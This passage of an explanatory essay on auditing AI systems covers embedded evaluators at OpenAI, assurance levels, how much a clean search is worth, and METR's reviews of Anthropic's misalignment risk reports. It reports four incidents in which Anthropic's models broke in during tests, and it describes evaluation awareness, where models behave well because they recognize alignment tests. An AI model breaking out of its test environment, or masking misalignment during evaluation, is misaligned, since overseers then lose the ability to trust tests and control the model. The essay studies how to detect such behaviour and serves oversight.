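Critics of OpenAI's arrangements mostly objected that evaluators got less than Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo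 has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. That could discourage employees who want to report a problem without a manager finding out.

OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that assessors were getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that mattered most for checking key safety claims. The company told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce supports part of the criticism, saying that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. It also says that it and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

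Mowshowitz welcomes the program and thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators, but says the program doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. Its help could still make OpenAI's models safer, but an organization that helps debug a training run shouldn't later certify the result.

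### Deep access for a few, or more independence for many

Companies have practical reasons to limit deep access to a few trusted groups. Each person with access could leak information, and each evaluator takes up the time of the company's researchers. But a trusted group could lose that access by criticizing the company. Researchers who use only the public product have less to lose, and they can publish without asking permission.

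A simple calculation shows when each approach works better. Suppose an embedded team has a 60 percent chance of finding a certain fault, and each of ten outside teams has a 10 percent chance. If the outside teams work independently and use different methods, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If all ten run the same test, the chance could be as low as 10 percent. If the evidence exists only in training records, ten outside teams have no better chance than one. A wide range of outsiders is therefore a good choice for checking something like whether men and women pass at similar rates, as long as they can get data. But some auditors need inside access to find out what a model learned to do in training.

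Outside researchers can also help check an embedded team's work. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results difficult to compare and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, EconoTimes reports. An embedded team could help by publishing its test questions and scoring rules, and by running the same tests on a model that anyone can download. Outside researchers could then check the method without access to the company's model. Transluce acknowledges that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public transparency and oversight.

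Governments could reduce the conflict by choosing and paying the embedded evaluators themselves, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. The Gujarat results suggest that it would matter who assigns the evaluators and who rechecks their work. It would also matter whether an AI company could end the arrangement after a bad report.

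## Stating the conclusion and keeping it current

An auditor with deep access and no ties to the employer can still mislead readers by writing only that the screener passed. They may assume that the auditor tested every part of the employer's claim and that the result still holds. A usable conclusion therefore states eight things.

| What the auditor states | What readers might otherwise assume |
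|---|---|
| The claim | The auditor checked whether the screener ignores sex, when the test covered only pass rates |
| System version and dates | A result from last year describes today's screener |
| Access | The auditor saw the full logs, when the employer supplied a spreadsheet |
| Methods | People labeled the cases, when an AI judge did |
| What the auditor didn't examine | Race raised no concerns, when nobody looked at it |
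| Redactions | The published evidence is all the evidence |
| Confidence | A ratio from 200 applicants of each sex is as reliable as one from 10,000 |
| When the conclusion lapses | The result still holds after the employer switches models |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* opens with its assessment window, February 16 to March 16, 2026, and a summary of the redactions.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format with six headings: the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the access and other resources, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. The first and last would be useful additions to the table, but none specifically covers when the result lapses. Brundage and colleagues also want a standard structure, with recommendations as well as findings. They would give the company's board the full report and the public a summary or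 redacted version.

A tidy format doesn't ensure that the evidence supports the claim. In Yoo's experiment with policy reports, reviewers rated reports most useful when they combined evidence from the text with evidence from a model's activations (4.92 out of 5, compared with 4.68 for text evidence alone). But the combined reports misused evidence more in all 60 cases. An auditor who cites a probe or an SAE feature should therefore explain which claim it supports and how.

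### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants commonly give one of two levels of assurance, neither of which is a guarantee. For reasonable assurance, which is usual for a company's annual accounts, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state that the accounts are right in all important respects. For limited assurance, which is common for quarterly accounts, the accountant does less work, mainly asking questions and looking for odd figures, and concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest a serious error.

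Suppose the employer claims that its software misreads fewer than 2 percent of résumés. One auditor checks 100 random files and finds none misread. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, so this auditor can report only that they found no problem. Another auditor checks 2,000 random files and finds 12 misread, which puts the rate at no more than about 1 percent. The second auditor can therefore affirm the employer's claim, despite finding more faults than the first.

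### Four levels for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop frontier models. The level describes how confident the auditor is rather than how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The cost estimates in the table are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost |
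|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks; API access to one system, its chain of thought and a little non-public information | Most of what the company states about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; grey-box access, sample logs, internal documents and staff interviews | The samples are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
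| AAL-3 (high) | Years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The chips and cryptographic tools are sound, and nobody has a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

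An AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Such a report resembles an accountant's limited assurance, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't call the work an audit. The testing can miss deliberate concealment and abilities that take skill to draw out. An AAL-2 auditor might report reproducing the company's tests and confirming that the company followed its release procedure. That auditor also checks that the tested system is the one in use, but could still miss a training run the company never disclosed.

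In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year. They described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. Some of the obstacles are technical. To rule out a large secret training run, an AAL-3 auditor has to account for how the company used its computing power, which is hard to do well. AAL-4 needs logs and hardware checks that would withstand a well-funded attempt to cheat.

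Other obstacles are organizational. AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors working over several years, and an oversight body that receives their unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. A long placement inside a company therefore wouldn't be enough. Brundage and colleagues suggested that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

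The levels weren't designed for an employer's screener, but an auditor of one can still list what the audit assumes without checking. For example, an auditor who never compared the employer's logs with the developer's invoices should state that the pass rates depend on the logs being complete.

### How much a clean search is worth

The value of a clean search depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the screener has a hidden flaw like the rowing-club rule. The search has a 60 percent chance of finding such a flaw if it exists, and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. After a clean result, the chance of a flaw is

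(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 2.3%

For example, if 50 of 1,000 such screeners have a flaw, the search clears 20 of those 50, along with 855 of the 950 sound ones. So 20 of the 875 cleared screeners have a flaw. The search flags the other 125, but only 30 of those are flawed, so a flag is more likely to be a false alarm than not.

The table shows how the result depends on the auditor's starting estimate and the search's chance of finding a flaw, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 10 percent.

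| Chance of finding a flaw | Chance of a flaw after a clean search, starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 2.3% | 10% |
| 30% | 3.9% | 16% |
| 10% | 5% | 20% |

In the last row, the search flags flawed and sound screeners equally often, so a clean result provides no information. If the auditor publishes the detection and false-alarm rates, readers who disagree with the auditor's starting estimate can redo the calculation with their own.

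The 60 percent figure would have to come from auditing games, where researchers already know the model's hidden flaws. The best tool in AuditBench, for instance, reached 58 percent, but only on planted flaws, and natural ones may be harder to find. If the auditor thinks the true detection rate is equally likely to be 60 or 10 percent, the average is 35 percent, and a search that finds nothing lowers the chance of a flaw only to 3.7 percent.

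A second clean search with the same accuracy would lower the 2.3 percent to about 1 percent, but only if the two searches make independent errors. Repeating the same search with the same tools might add almost no evidence.

Auditors can get some evidence of how well a real search works by checking whether it finds known cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first review missed one of four break-ins by its models. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found all four known incidents and no others as severe.

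That is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6 percent of the time. All four also happened in tests from the same outside partner, so the search might be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claim

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses catastrophic risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It rates this risk as low for the models the company had in mid-July. The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

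In October, METR published an outside review of the assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

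A simplified calculation shows why the reason is important. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model is misaligned, a 1 percent chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50 percent chance that the safeguards would fail:

0.20 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.1%

If a more capable model raises the second figure to 30 percent and nothing else changes, the risk rises thirtyfold, to 3 percent. These numbers are invented, but any estimate that is low mainly because of limited capabilities will rise in the same way as capabilities improve.

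The review therefore supports the conclusion that a catastrophe from the July models was unlikely. It doesn't establish that those models were aligned or that the safeguards would have contained a misaligned one, and it doesn't support a low risk rating for later, more capable models. It also isn't evidence that the July models were misaligned, because it only failed to rule that out.

The review also rested on limited evidence, since the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They called their review relatively lightweight. On its own, it would not meet AAL-1, which includes testing a system through its API. Unpublished examples in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let METR publish it without redactions, and the reviewers changed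 none of their conclusions in response to the company's feedback.

#### Four reasons that may not be independent

Part of Anthropic's argument is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behavior widely. It gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to cause problems, the particular training these models received, and the results of its alignment tests. It concludes no more than "unlikely" from any one of these reasons alone.

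Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But if models behave well because they recognize alignment tests, the results could be wrong for both current and earlier models, which would weaken two of the four reasons at once. Anthropic lists this problem, called evaluation awareness, among the limitations of its argument. In a March review of the company's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were, partly because of evaluation awareness.

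#### Agreeing with a claim but not with the evidence

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it found Anthropic's February report inadequate and would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report. Anthropic's evidence included a small staff survey in which the company counted a missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

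Short summaries of such reviews tend to leave out important details. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, covers the October review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading gives both parts of the conclusion but omits the role of limited capabilities, which readers need to know about to judge how long the conclusion will hold.

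### When a conclusion lapses

A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities should lapse when the company starts using a more capable one. Cotra warns that it is hard to say with confidence how large the risk of losing control of AI could be, even a few months ahead.

Some conclusions can cover later versions of a system if they clearly state their limits. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope.

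Brundage and colleagues want each certification to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If a condition changes, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certification until a review is complete. Companies would warn auditors of upcoming changes. Slow-moving matters such as governance would get a full review once or twice a year, while new releases and serious incidents would prompt separate reviews. For the job screener, the triggers might be as follows.

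| Change | What the auditor repeats |
|---|---|
| A new model, or further training or compression of the old one | The whole audit |
| A new system prompt, filter or text-extraction program | A quick check on saved applications, then the full tests if scores move |
| A new cutoff | Pass rates and impact ratios |
| New kinds of job, or a different mix of applicants | Pass rates and error rates for the new pool |
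| More authority, such as rejecting people without a recruiter | The whole audit, against a stricter standard |
| A serious incident or a cluster of similar complaints | The tests that should have caught the fault |
| Missing logs or a gap in monitoring | Every finding that relied on those records |
| Evidence that one of the auditor's methods misses faults | Every clean result from that method |
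| A new law or threshold | The comparison of existing results with the standard |
| A year with none of these changes | The whole audit |

Auditors haven't agreed on how large a change must be to require a new audit. An employer that corrects a typo in the system prompt shouldn't have to pay for one, since rerunning the saved applications would probably be enough. For pass rates, the auditor can set the trigger in advance. The employer's impact ratio of 0.90 would fall to the four-fifths threshold if women's pass rate dropped from 27 to 24 percent and men's stayed at 30. The auditor might require a new audit if women's rate falls to 25.5 percent, a ratio of 0.85, to leave time to act before the screener crosses the threshold.

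### Two conclusions from the same evidence

Suppose the auditor compares pass rates in a random sample of last year's applicants, submits pairs of applications that differ only in a sign of sex, and checks 2,000 résumés for misreadings. The employer could publish this summary:

> An independent audit of our AI screener, which handles 200,000 applications a year, found that it meets the four-fifths rule and reads 99.4 percent of résumés correctly. The auditor found no evidence of hidden rules. Applicants can be confident that the screener is fair and accurate.

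The auditor could write this instead:

> The auditor tested whether the employer's screener (version 3.2, cutoff 70) treated men and women alike in 2025 and ignored their sex. The employer supplied its logs, uploaded files and system prompt without redactions, but not the model's weights or activations. In a random sample of 10,000 men and 10,000 women, 30 percent of men and 27 percent of women passed. The impact ratio was 0.90 (95 percent interval: 0.86 to 0.94), which is above the four-fifths threshold. In 1,000 paired applications submitted in March 2026, versions with a sign that the applicant was male passed more often, by 1.6 percentage points (0.4 to 2.8), which is evidence against the claim that the screener ignores sex. The software misread 0.6 percent of résumés (0.3 to 1.0). The auditor did not examine race, test whether high scorers were better qualified, or search for hidden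 rules. This conclusion lapses on March 31, 2027, or earlier if the employer changes the model, prompt, filters or cutoff.

Every figure in the employer's summary is correct, but the summary leaves out the paired tests, which contradict one of the employer's claims. The 99.4 percent figure measures how well the software extracts text, not how well the screener judges applicants. The auditor found no hidden rules because nobody looked for any, so that finding doesn't make a hidden rule less likely. The summary also has no version or date, so the employer could still be showing it to applicants in 2028, after replacing the model twice.
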